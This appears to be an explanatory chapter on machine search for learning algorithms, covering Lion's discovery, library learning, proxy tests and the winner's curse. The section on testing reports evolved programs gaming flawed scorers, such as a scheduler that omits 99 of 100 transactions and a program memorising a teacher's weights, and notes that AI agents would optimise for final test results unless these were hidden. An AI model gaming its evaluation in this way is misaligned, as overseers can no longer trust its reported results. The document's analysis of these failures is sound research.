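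Irwan Bello and colleagues at Google built Neural Optimizer Search in 2017 to find new optimizer formulas. Its building blocks included very specific operations, such as clipping a value at 0.00001. One formula it found, AddSign, doubles the gradient step for a weight when the gradient has the same sign as its recent average, and skips the step when the signs differ. The formula is new, but all its ingredients come from existing optimizers.

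### A space in which theory guarantees every candidate

Lu and colleagues tried an approach between copying existing algorithms and starting from nothing. They searched for rules for how far a reinforcement learning system should change its behaviour after each batch of experience. The system gives each action a probability of being chosen and estimates the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the average action. Raising the probability of good actions helps, but large changes are risky because the estimates are noisy. PPO therefore gives no extra credit for changing a probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%.

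Lu and colleagues used a framework called Mirror Learning, in which this limit is one example of a penalty for change. The penalty can have any form, as long as it is never negative and is both zero and flat where nothing has changed. Every such penalty gives an algorithm whose behaviour provably never gets worse and eventually becomes the best possible. The proof assumes that each step finds an exact maximum, but practical versions approximate it with a few steps of gradient ascent.

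A neural network represented the penalty during the search. In the short formula that Lu and colleagues derived from it, the credit minus the penalty for an action with an advantage of 1 is

2 × tanh((*r* − 1)/2)

where *r* is the new probability divided by the old one. This equals 0.49 when *r* is 1.5 and 1.52 when *r* is 3, and it never reaches 2, so the incentive fades gradually instead of stopping at a limit. For an action with an advantage of −1, the formula lowers the probability to about 56% of its old value and pushes it back up if it falls further. PPO has no such push. The effect is to keep the system trying actions that currently look bad, in case the estimates are wrong.

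Lu and colleagues call this push "rollback", a term from a 2020 paper by other researchers. They also note that the learned penalty encourages varied behaviour, which people had previously encouraged with an explicit bonus. The search therefore found a new way to get effects that researchers already wanted.

They also tried learning the penalty from scratch instead of starting near PPO's. The learned penalty partly reproduced PPO's limit, but only for actions with a negative advantage. It performed much worse than the version that started near PPO, even though it was trained on 350 accelerator chips for two days and the other version on four graphics processors for the same time. The comparison is rough because the two versions used different networks and training tasks, and both were still improving when training stopped. The theoretical guarantee cannot explain the difference, since every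 penalty in the space has it. In this case, starting near PPO appears to have helped more than the additional hardware.

### Can a search build its own vocabulary?

If the right operations make such a difference, a search might do better by inventing its own. Haase thought AM had already done this to some extent. Once it had defined numbers, it could define primes briefly in terms of them, and this mattered at least as much as the fit with Lisp. But the heuristic that created numbers worked only on structures such as bags and lists, so AM could not apply it to the numbers themselves. Haase argued that a discovery program can keep making discoveries only if it can use the concepts it produces as inputs to the same process.

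The modern version of this idea is library learning, and its best-known system is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021. As *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) explains, DreamCoder alternates between two activities. In the "wake" phase, it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks using its current library of operations. In the "sleep" phase, it looks for fragments that recur in the successful programs and adds a fragment to the library if this reduces the total

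length of the library + length of all the programs written with it

For example, the three lines of rescaling code take 32 bits wherever they appear, at about 10.7 bits per statement. Storing them in the library takes about 32 bits once, and each use then takes 10.7 bits. If only one program needs the code, the total rises from 32 to 43 bits, and DreamCoder would leave it out of the library. If two programs need it, the total falls from 64 to about 53 bits, so the code becomes a new operation. The search then gets the 2.3-million-fold advantage even though no designer chose the operation.

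DreamCoder also trains a neural network to guess which operations a task will need. According to *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), the network learns from the programs that solved earlier tasks and from "dreams", invented tasks whose solutions DreamCoder makes by combining library operations at random. The library and the network both change the prior for later searches.

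A fragment can enter the library only after the search has solved tasks without it, which is difficult when working programs are very rare. A fragment that shortens solutions to past tasks may also be useless for the next one. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies this problem by having learners form abstractions one at a time, without knowing which tasks will follow.

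Later systems have made library learning faster and extended it to new subjects. *VeriBase* (2026) describes three such systems. Stitch finds shared fragments more efficiently, LILO adds a language model and documents each new operation, and DreamProver builds libraries of lemmas for mathematical proofs. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) applies the idea to libraries of numerical functions. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) has a language model write its own planning concepts. The model still needed a few hand-made examples, unrelated to the task, to write concepts that were neither too detailed nor too general.

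None of these systems searches for learning algorithms, and DreamCoder's original tasks involved lists, text and graphics. AutoML-Zero had no reusable functions, but Real and colleagues did part of the library learning by hand. To interpret the evolved programs, they looked for pieces of code that had appeared in several independent runs, then inserted them into simpler algorithms to see whether they helped. A library learner would have turned these pieces into operations and searched again.

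Doing this automatically would probably make AutoML-Zero's search much more efficient, because it could build a deep network by reusing one stored layer. It is less clear that the search would find anything unfamiliar. The recurring pieces that Real and colleagues could explain were known techniques, such as noisy ReLUs and learning-rate decay, so a library built from them would mainly help the search find new combinations of those techniques.

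## Is the Lion optimizer a real discovery?

The optimizer Lion, published in 2023, was the strongest candidate for a new learning method before language models became the main tool for program search. Its update rule differs from those of earlier optimizers and measurably improves some results. However, its components were already known, and only some independent tests on language models found that it beats AdamW.

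### A search that started from AdamW

For every weight, AdamW keeps a running average *m* of recent gradients and a running average *v* of their squares. Each step moves the weight by the learning rate times *m*/√*v*, so a weight whose gradients are always large doesn't take larger steps than the rest. AdamW also applies weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, by Xiangning Chen and colleagues, most of them at Google, describes the search for Lion. The search started with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. Each candidate program received the weights, the gradient and the learning rate, along with two variables that kept their contents between steps and that it could use in any way. Neural Optimizer Search, by contrast, had supplied momentum already computed. The extra freedom mattered because Lion is distinctive in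 how it uses momentum. The available functions included one that takes the sign of a number and one that computes weighted averages.

Each search used 100 of Google's TPU v2 chips for about 72 hours. It generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but most duplicated earlier ones, so only 20,000 to 30,000 needed testing. The researchers ran five searches starting from AdamW, then another round starting from the best program they had found. In total, the searches used about 3,000 chip-days, or eight years on a single chip.

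"Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms", the paper that introduced Lion, compared evolution with two simpler methods that had four times as much computing power. Evolution did much better than random search. It also clearly beat a method that could change only AdamW's constants, so the search had done more than retune AdamW.

### When better scores stop helping

The proxy tasks used a three-layer image classifier and a two-layer language model. The target tasks were more than 10,000 times larger, and some took days on 512 newer chips. A search can meta-overfit across such a gap, which means its programs keep improving on the proxy tasks but get worse on larger ones.

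To measure this, the researchers tested programs on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. In one run, results on the larger task began to decline after about 15% of the search, and in another after about 90%. The proxy score alone did not show this decline. Across 50 runs, half began to meta-overfit early, while some did so much later. The runs that meta-overfit later tended to produce programs that did better on the larger task.

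The researchers therefore tested promising programs on increasingly large tasks. A program that beat the baseline on a task 10 times larger than the proxy moved on to one 100 times larger. They chose Lion for its simplicity and low memory use as well as its scores. The final tasks were more than 100 times larger still, so this testing reduced the risk of a bad choice but didn't remove it.

Shorter searches tended to produce simple variants of AdamW, including one that tracks squared gradients as AdaGrad (2011) does and one that resembles AdaBelief (2020).

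### From 21 statements to six

The winning program had 21 statements. Here it is with simplified notation and rounded constants, where *g* is the gradient, *w* the weight and *u* the update. The comments show what happened to each statement:

```
g  = clip(g, lr)          # people removed it
m  = clip(m, lr)          # software removed it
a  = sqrt(0.627)          # software removed it
b  = sign(v)              # software removed it
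b  = v - v                # software removed it
g  = arcsin(g)            # people removed it
m  = 0.1*g + 0.9*v        # kept
s  = m * m                # people: part of sign(m)
v  = 1.109*m - 0.109*g    # people simplified it
a  = tanh(a)              # software removed it
lr = lr * 0.000217        # people made it a setting
u  = m * lr               # kept
s  = sqrt(s)              # people: part of sign(m)
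u  = u / s                # people: part of sign(m)
d  = lr * 0.46            # kept, weight decay
s  = s * s                # software removed it
d  = d * w                # kept, weight decay
m  = cosh(u)              # people removed it
lr = tan(1.457)           # software removed it
u  = u + d                # kept
lr = cos(a)               # software removed it
```

The software traced which statements affected the program's outputs and deleted the eight that didn't. It had to keep the line that sets *m* to a hyperbolic cosine (cosh), because *m* is an output. The researchers deleted that line because the next step overwrites *m* without using its value. They also removed the clipping and the arcsine after finding that the results were just as good without them.

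Three of the remaining statements square *m*, take the square root and divide *m* by the result. A number divided by its own size is 1 or −1, so these statements compute the sign of *m*. They look like a modified piece of AdamW, which divides *m* by the square root of an average of squares, whereas the evolved program squares the average. The search could have used the sign function directly, since the program already contains one in a line that has no effect.

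The first of the two averaging lines mixes in 10% of the new gradient, and the second removes almost all of it before storing the result. Together they amount to a single running average that keeps 99.8% of its old value at each step. The researchers used rounder constants and got 99%, which shortens the average's memory from about 560 steps to about 100. People therefore influenced Lion's default memory as well as its simplified form.

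The stored average takes the name *m* in the finished algorithm, and λ sets the strength of the weight decay:

*c* = 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*

*w* ← *w* − learning rate × (sign(*c*) + λ*w*)

*m* ← 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

### One step of each optimizer

Suppose that two weights, A and B, have gradients of the same typical size, with √*v* equal to 0.4. Recent gradients for A mostly agree, while those for B nearly cancel out. Without weight decay, one step looks like this:

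| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum before the step | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| New gradient | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.9 × momentum + 0.1 × gradient | 0.21 | −0.012 |
| AdamW's change, as a multiple of the learning rate | −0.525 | +0.03 |
| Lion's change, as a multiple of the learning rate | −1 | +1 |
| Momentum that AdamW stores | 0.21 | −0.012 |
| Momentum that Lion stores | 0.201 | 0.0168 |

AdamW barely moves B, because the evidence about its direction is weak. Lion moves both weights equally far, so it needs a smaller learning rate, often a tenth of AdamW's. The researchers suggest that the noise from steps like B's helps a model generalize. Lion also responds quickly to new gradients while the influence of older ones fades slowly. Its step for B follows the new gradient, but its stored momentum stays positive.

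Lion doesn't use *v*, so it stores one number per weight where AdamW stores two. In one case, this let the researchers train an image classifier on 8 chips instead of 16.

### What was already known

People had been using the sign of the gradient for decades before Lion. In 2018, Jeremy Bernstein and colleagues published signSGD, which moves each weight by a fixed amount against the sign of its gradient. They also published a momentum variant called Signum, which uses the sign of a running average of the gradients instead. Lion keeps a similar running average, but uses one averaging rate to compute its step and another to update the average. If the two rates were equal, Lion's step would be identical to Signum's, apart from weight decay.

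The second rate makes a difference. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* compares Lion with two versions that have a single rate, on the standard ImageNet collection of photographs. The figures are percentages classified correctly:

| Optimizer | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 78.89 | 80.12 |
| Sign of momentum, rate 0.9 | 78.23 | 79.54 |
| Sign of momentum, rate 0.99 | 78.19 | 79.90 |
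| Lion, both rates | 79.46 | 80.77 |

The sign method performs slightly worse than AdamW with one momentum decay rate and slightly better with two. This holds for both models.

Giving extra weight to the newest gradient was not new either. NAdam, which Timothy Dozat published in 2016, does so by applying the averaging formula twice. But a single setting controls both NAdam's memory and the weight of the newest gradient. With a memory of 100 steps, the newest gradient gets about 2% of the weight, compared with 10% in Lion. Raising that weight to 10% would shorten NAdam's memory to about 20 steps.

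Jerry Ma and Denis Yarats had separated the two settings in 2019 with quasi-hyperbolic momentum, whose update is a weighted average of the momentum and the new gradient. Lion computes *c* with the same formula, using a weight of about 0.91 on the updated momentum. Lion therefore takes the sign of a known kind of momentum and combines it with standard weight decay.

Lion passes the first two tests on the novelty checklist, because the whole combination appears to be new and no change of settings turns Signum or NAdam into it. It does less well on how much the search contributed. The designers supplied the gradients, AdamW as a starting point, and functions for signs and averages, and then they simplified the result. But the search found the two-rate momentum, which they had not supplied, by changing a part of the optimizer that earlier searches had fixed.

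### An explanation after the fact

Nobody derived Lion from a theory, so mathematicians had to work out afterwards what it does. In 2024, Lizhang Chen and colleagues showed that Lion with weight decay minimizes the loss under a limit on the size of every weight. The limit comes from the update rule, in which the sign term pushes a weight with a strength of 1 and weight decay pulls it back with a strength of λ times its size. The two cancel out when the size reaches 1/λ, so the weight can't grow beyond that. One of the image classifiers used a λ of 10, which limits its weights to between −0.1 and 0.1.

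The proof is harder than this argument because the loss doesn't have to fall at every step. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) gives a version of the proof for a wider family of optimizers. It combines the loss and the momentum into one quantity, a Lyapunov function, that keeps falling in the limit of very small steps.

Sfyraki and Wang (2025), in *Lions and Muons*, proved that Lion is also a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a way of solving problems with constraints that dates from 1956. Lion's update can be rewritten as

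*w* ← (1 − *a*)*w* + *a* × (−sign(*c*)/λ)

where *a* is the learning rate times λ. The allowed weights form a box, and −sign(*c*)/λ is one of its corners. Each step moves the weights a small fraction of the way towards the corner that looks best according to recent gradients.

The same method with a different limit gives Muon, a human-designed optimizer from 2024 that treats each layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting them one at a time. Researchers have since combined Muon with Lion. *LionMuon* (Bolatov, Riabinin and colleagues, 2026) alternates a Muon step with one or more Lion steps, which take less computation. It reached a lower loss than either optimizer alone on language models with 124 million and 355 million parameters. *OLion* (2026) applies both ideas in every step and reports lower loss than Lion, Muon and AdamW on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

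Lion thus passes the checklist's test of whether others can build on a discovery, but the theory does not explain its most distinctive feature, the use of two averaging rates. Sfyraki and Wang's result holds for one rate as well as two, and the convergence analysis by Bolatov and colleagues also allows equal rates as an optimal choice. The second rate did help in Bolatov and colleagues' experiments. Alternating the two kinds of step with a single rate closed about two thirds of the gap between Muon and their best result, and adding the second rate closed the rest.

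### Gains on images and on language

The original results were strongest for images. These are some of the comparisons with AdamW, or with Adafactor, a relative of AdamW that uses less memory:

| Task | AdamW or Adafactor | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, ViT-B/16 classifier | 75.48% | 77.44% |
| The same, with heavily altered training images | 80.12% | 80.77% |
| ImageNet accuracy, older ResNet-50 design | 76.34% | 76.45% |
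| Average on 21 language tests, 7.5-billion-parameter model | 61.3 | 61.7 |

Lion also reached the same accuracy with up to five times less computation when training on a large internal image dataset, and it needed 2.3 times fewer steps to train an image generator.

The language results were mixed. On a collection of books, Lion trained the largest of three small models about twice as fast as AdamW did. But on a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), Lion and Adafactor predicted text equally well at every model size up to 7.5 billion parameters. The Lion researchers acknowledged that text prediction was arguably a more reliable measure than the language tests in the table, where Lion came out slightly ahead. They also warned that Lion probably has no advantage when each training step uses fewer than 64 examples, since the sign of a noisy gradient is often wrong.

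Independent benchmarks have since tested Lion on language models. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that Lion did poorly with small batches but improved with larger ones. It beat AdamW on a model with 124 million parameters, provided the learning rate rose slowly enough at the start of training. At 720 million parameters, it fell behind AdamW even with batches of a million tokens.

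In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) tuned each optimizer separately. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so a shared value would handicap one of them. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes faster, but its disadvantage grew as models went from 130 million to 520 million parameters. Other new optimizers also did worse relative to AdamW as models grew.

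Bolatov and colleagues found that Lion beat AdamW at 355 million parameters, but they had copied every setting from a smaller model. The comparison by Wen and colleagues deserves more weight because they tuned the optimizers carefully, and it fits the original finding of no difference on the largest language dataset. But it covered only language models, so it doesn't contradict Lion's gains on images.

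Lion's clearest remaining advantage is that it needs little compute. *OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 optimizers and found that Lion took the least time per update at 350 million and 1 billion parameters. Google has used Lion for the model that predicts clicks on search ads, and MosaicML used it to train its open language model MPT-7B in 2023.

Muon is now the main challenger to AdamW for large language models. Bolatov and colleagues list Moonlight, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 among the models trained with Muon or a variant of it. The search that found Lion could not have produced Muon, because its functions did not include matrix multiplication.

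## Do cheap tests pick algorithms that work at full scale?

Each search for Lion tested roughly 25,000 candidates, each for up to 20 minutes on one chip. At the full 20 minutes, that is 347 days on one chip, or about three and a half days on 100 chips. The largest tasks the researchers later used to check Lion took days on 512 newer chips. If one such training run takes three days, testing all 25,000 candidates this way would take 205 years on 512 of the newer chips, or three and a half days on 11 million of them.

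A search therefore has to choose among its candidates using small tests, which can go wrong in three ways. An algorithm that wins on small models may lose on large ones, like the programs that meta-overfitted in the Lion search. A mediocre candidate may get the top score by luck. Or a program may exploit a mistake in the scoring code and score well without doing the task.

### Optimizers that fade as models grow

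People who design optimizers by hand also test ideas on small models, so their track record shows how far such tests can be trusted. Wen and colleagues, who found little benefit from Lion on language models in their benchmark, compared AdamW with ten challengers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Papers introducing new optimizers had typically claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. Wen and colleagues measured speed by how much training data an optimizer needs to reach a given loss. For example, an optimizer that needs 10 billion tokens to reach the loss AdamW reaches with 13 billion is 1.3 times as fast.

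None of the ten optimizers was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Much of the claimed advantage came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Several papers had used the AdamW settings from the published GPT-3 recipe, and Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made training a 100-million-parameter model about twice as fast. For their benchmark, they tuned every setting of every optimizer, one at a time, until no change helped.

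The remaining gains shrank as the models grew. Muon and Soap, another matrix-based optimizer, were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that larger size, the model trained with Muon did no better on ten standard language tests, averaging 66.98 compared with 67.15 for the one trained with AdamW. Wen and colleagues extended the trend to 7 billion parameters and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW.

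The ranking also depended on how long training lasted. Muon was the best of the eleven optimizers when models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times as many. Optimizers also changed places within a single training run, as the learning rate fell towards the end. So a test that stops training early can pick the wrong optimizer even if the model is the right size.

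*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, introduces Hyperball, a method that keeps most of Muon's advantage. Doubling every number in a weight matrix often makes almost no difference to a modern network, because a later step rescales the result. The matrix's direction is what matters, if we think of the matrix as one long vector. An update of length 1 turns a matrix of length 50 by about 1.1 degrees, but turns one of length 100 by only 0.6 degrees. Weight decay shrinks the matrices, so it indirectly controls how fast they turn. Hyperball controls this directly by fixing the length of each matrix and of each update.

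Muon with Hyperball (MuonH) was 20 to 30% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, while Muon with ordinary weight decay was about 10% faster. MuonH's lead grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, it also finished with a lower loss than AdamW, but the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so this comparison doesn't meet the standard of their own benchmark.

These results suggest that the small tests correctly picked Muon, and that it lost part of its advantage in larger models because ordinary weight decay didn't suit them. This explanation is more hopeful than the one the first study seemed to offer, but it rests mostly on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Hyperball may also make small tests more reliable. When the researchers made networks deeper or wider, the best learning rate changed by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball and 2 to 4 with weight decay,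 so settings found on a small network carry over better with Hyperball.

Hyperball itself would have failed a hasty test. It starts slightly behind ordinary weight decay and overtakes it only as the learning rate falls.

### Would a small search have picked the transformer?

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both designs at sizes ranging from 1.6 million parameters to somewhere between 20 and 30 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extrapolated to 2023 training budgets and estimated that switching to transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352.

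They also tried to account for all the progress in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and arrived at a total factor of 3,360, or nearly 12 doublings. More than 10 of those doublings came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help more as models grow. The other changes they tested, such as new activation functions and normalization methods, mostly improved efficiency by less than a factor of two each. They extrapolated the large figures from very small models, but they measured the widening gap between the two designs directly.

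On this evidence, a small search would have chosen the transformer over the LSTM if both had been among its candidates. A factor of 7.9 is large enough to detect easily, though it includes later refinements, so the original 2017 design would have had a smaller lead. But the search would have greatly underestimated the eventual gain, measuring a single-digit factor when the gain turned out to be in the hundreds.

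A small proxy task can reject an algorithm that would do better at full scale. Suppose that a new learning rule needs four times as much computation as its rival on the proxy task, but that its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. It would match its rival at 100 times the proxy's scale and be four times as efficient at 10,000 times, which is roughly the gap between Lion's proxy and target tasks. A search that ranks candidates by proxy score would discard it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that such algorithms exist. Nobody knows how common they are, because researchers rarely pay for a large test of an idea that did poorly in a small one.

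The study is more encouraging about optimizers, because the advantage of Adam (AdamW's predecessor) over plain gradient descent stayed roughly constant as the models grew. But all of these models were smaller than any in the optimizer benchmark, where Muon's lead changed with model size.

Small tests can also mislead about how well changes work together. Multiplying the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured for each change separately gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave 7.9. If a search scores each change separately and then combines the best ones in one algorithm, the total gain will probably also be smaller than the product of the separate gains.

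### The winner's curse

Even if a proxy task ranks algorithms perfectly on average, its scores are noisy because each training run's result depends on the random starting weights and the order of the data. The top-scoring candidate was probably lucky as well as good, so its score tends to overstate its quality. This effect, called the winner's curse, gets worse as the number of candidates rises.

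Suppose the baseline has a true accuracy of 80%, and chance shifts each measured score by about half a percentage point (one standard deviation). If a search tests 25,000 candidates that are all as good as the baseline, the highest score will be about 82%, and the apparent two-point improvement will be due entirely to chance.

Now suppose that one of the 25,000 algorithms really is better, with a true accuracy of 81%. To beat the luckiest of the others, it has to score about a point above its true accuracy. Its chance of finishing first is only about one in 40, so the search will almost certainly discard it.

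Retesting helps a great deal. If the researchers run the top 1,000 candidates another 16 times each and use only the new scores, the noise in each average falls to an eighth of a point. The better candidate makes the top 1,000 about 60% of the time, and when it does, it almost always wins the retest. The retest takes 16,000 runs, fewer than the original search. Retesting only the top 100 would cut the chance of success to about 26%, because the better candidate would often miss the shortlist.

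Noise in reinforcement learning can be far larger than this. One program that *RLDISCOVER* evolved, for a simulated robot arm that has to pick up and place an object, scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three training runs that differed only in their random seed. The study reports the average, 964.7, as 141 times the baseline's 6.8, but two of the three runs scored below the baseline. The program can evidently learn the task, which the baseline never did, but three runs are too few to estimate reliably how often it will.

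### Scheduling one transaction out of 100

Luck also affects comparisons between search methods. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, three strategies for language-model-guided search. All three used the same language model but organised the search differently, for example in how they chose which earlier programs to build on. Each strategy ran 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 candidate programs per run. The tasks were scheduling, data-transfer and geometry problems rather than learning algorithms.

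Researchers usually rank search methods by the results of one to three runs each. This would have put EvoX last on a task that involved sending data to many places cheaply, because its single runs had the lowest average score. Yet its best result from 40 runs was higher than either rival's. The best way to divide a fixed budget into runs also differed between methods. With a tenth of the full budget on one of the scheduling tasks, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 programs each, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. A claim that one search method beats another may therefore hold only for the budget used in the comparison.

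The most striking result came from a task in which programs had to put database transactions in an order that finishes them quickly. There were three workloads of 100 transactions each, and the score was a million divided by one plus the total time. These were the best programs from 40 runs:

| Strategy | Best score | Transactions scheduled, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | About 255 |
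| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 3 |

The scoring code rejected schedules that listed a transaction twice, but it didn't check that every transaction was included. AdaEvolve's winning program scheduled one transaction from each workload and left out the other 99. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45 transactions from one workload. The only program of the three that scheduled every transaction had the lowest score.

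Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs used the trick of scheduling almost nothing, which distorted both its average and its best score. If both runs scored close to 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, and without those two runs AdaEvolve would fall from first to last in the single-run ranking too.

More runs can make up for bad luck, but they do not fix this problem, because a program that exploits the scoring code gets a high score every time. A larger search also has more chances to find the exploit. Oved and colleagues see this as an advantage of many runs, since they expose flaws in the benchmark. However, someone must read the winning program to notice the flaw, which is easy for a scheduler that skips 99 transactions and harder for a long learning algorithm with a subtle flaw.

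A program can also exploit its test even when the code has no bugs. One AutoML-Zero program, tested with only one teacher, stored that teacher's weights instead of learning them.

### Testing in stages

Most searches now screen candidates with quick tests and give longer tests to the survivors. *RLDISCOVER* trains each candidate once for 50,000 steps, trains the more promising ones twice for 200,000 steps, and gives five finalists three full runs of a million steps. For 230 candidates, this took about 87 hours of GPU time, compared with an estimated 1,330 hours for testing all of them in full. But the first stage covers only 5% of a full run, so it might eliminate a method like Hyperball, which starts slowly and wins at the end.

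The later stages should also discard the earlier scores, as in the example with 16 new runs. *Revisiting Learning to Delegate* (2026), which uses a language model to find methods for planning vehicle routes, tests each program for 60 seconds, then runs the promising ones again from scratch for 120 seconds. A new program replaces the current best only if it wins by a set margin in the longer test. The final program is then tested on problems not used in the search. The new run removes most of the luck from the first score, and the margin prevents tiny differences from changing which program is kept.

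How a test is shortened matters as much as how many stages there are. Kon, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy*, searched for better prefetchers, the parts of a processor that predict which data it will need next. One full evaluation took more than a day. They checked their quicker tests on eight published designs whose full results they knew. Shortening every simulation barely changed the ranking, but running fewer simulations changed which design came first. In this case, running short simulations of many kinds of work was better than running full-length simulations of only a few.

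That advice needs care with learning algorithms, because cutting a training run short can change how they rank. A safer way to shorten the test is to plan a short run, so that the learning rate falls to its final value before anyone measures the result. Wen and colleagues recommend comparing optimizers only at the end of training.

Tests on new tasks catch programs that have adapted too closely to the ones used in the search. They don't catch a flaw in the scoring code if the same code scores the new tasks. The scheduler that skips 99 transactions, for example, would score just as well on a new workload. To find such a flaw, researchers need a second, independently written scorer or a person who reads the code. The search must also have no access to the final test results. Kon and colleagues automatically removed these from everything their AI agents could read, because the agents would otherwise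 have started to optimize for them.

### Predicting results at larger sizes

Another approach is to test each candidate at several small sizes and extrapolate the trend. This could keep the search from discarding the hypothetical rule that starts out a quarter as efficient as its rival. At ten times the proxy's size it would be half as efficient, and by extrapolation the two would tie at 100 times the proxy's size.

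Extrapolation works well for some purposes. Wen and colleagues used results from smaller models to predict the best AdamW settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the loss achieved by full tuning. But each optimizer needed tuned results for 12 combinations of model size and training data. Nobody could do that for 25,000 candidates, so the method suits only the few that survive earlier tests, and a rule that starts badly may be eliminated before then.

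Extrapolating from small models can also go wrong on important questions. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues used trends from smaller models to decide how to divide a larger computing budget between model size and training data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, which required much more data than the earlier trends had suggested. The two recommendations are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's group tested but diverge at larger ones. Later researchers blamed the mistake partly on the small size of the original models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following the 2020 advice with a 2023 computing budget would have required 3.7 times as much computation for the same result.

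The prediction that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters has a similar weakness, since it rests on 16 much smaller training runs. The company behind Kimi K2, a far larger model, still chose a variant of Muon. This suggests that the prediction was too pessimistic, though it isn't a controlled comparison.

### Searching for a better test

A search could also look for a good quick test. Kon and colleagues tried this by extending DuoDiscover, an earlier framework for AI agents that use faster and slower tests. The agents wrote both the prefetchers and their own quick tests, called yardsticks, which took between a second and 34 minutes. Each time a design went on to the slower test, the system recorded how well the agent's yardstick had agreed with the result.

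In 13 days, the agents tried about 19,800 designs on yardsticks, 1,521 on the slower test and 22 on the full evaluation. Running the full evaluation on every design in sequence would have taken more than 50 years. The best design made processors 9.2% faster than the standard prefetchers did, compared with 3.5% for the best human entry in a recent competition. Most of the programs in the full evaluation were new to the search, so this is strong evidence that machine-written proxies can work, at least for hardware design.

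*Janus* (2026) judges its cheap tests by how well their top choices match the best programs among those with real results. This is sensible because a search needs to identify the best candidates, and errors about mediocre ones matter less. When a program that a test ranks highly fails the real evaluation, the system gives that test less weight for similar programs. However, the search decides which programs get a real evaluation, so the system may never detect a test's errors about the kinds of programs that test rejects, which are likely to include unfamiliar learning rules.

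A search for a proxy also needs results that take a lot of compute to produce. *Bi-EZP* (2026) evolves formulas that estimate how good a network design is before any training. The finished formula takes almost no compute to use, but finding it requires the real accuracies of trained networks. *Bi-EZP* requires the formula to be fixed before anyone looks at scores from a new setting, because otherwise the test would mean little.

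A proxy test overfits when it is fitted to too few full-scale results. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an AI agent tried 34 methods of predicting a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had results from six models, and its prediction error on those six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model that the agent had never seen, the error rose from 3.90 points to 4.00.

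Anyone searching for a proxy for large-scale training would face the same shortage of examples. Even the benchmark by Wen and colleagues includes only eleven optimizers, and only four of those have results at 1.2 billion parameters.

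## Does more computing power lead to new learning rules?

More computing power has helped produce a learning rule that outperforms many hand-designed ones, but that rule is a neural network, and people designed much of the system around it. The attempt of this kind that used the most computing power was less successful. Within four years, an optimizer trained in 4.5 hours on one graphics processor had outperformed it on large models.

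### The argument from history

The best-known case for scaling is a short essay by Sutton (2019). *The Bitter Lesson* argues that researchers plan as if they will always have the computers they have now, even though computation keeps getting cheaper. Building human knowledge into a system helps for the length of a project, but over decades, general methods that can use more computation overtake it. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Speech recognition and computer vision followed the same pattern, as did Go 20 years after chess. Sutton concludes that people should build in only the methods a machine needs to make its own discoveries.

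In these examples, people invented the search and learning methods that won, and computation made them successful. Clune proposed automating this invention too, with AI-generating algorithms that would design network architectures, learning algorithms and training environments. The alternative is for people to find the right version of dozens of building blocks and then combine them, but a version that works well with some blocks may fail with others. Clune thought the automated approach was somewhat more likely to reach general AI first, partly because it could easily use growing amounts of computation, but was very uncertain about this.

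Learning rules also take much longer to test than chess programs, so the argument is most plausible for searches that get a lot of information from each test.

### Adjusting a rule by its own gradient

Under a uniform prior, a blind search with a million times more computing power can cover programs that are fewer than two statements longer. Meta-learning can use computation much better, because testing a rule can show which way to change it.

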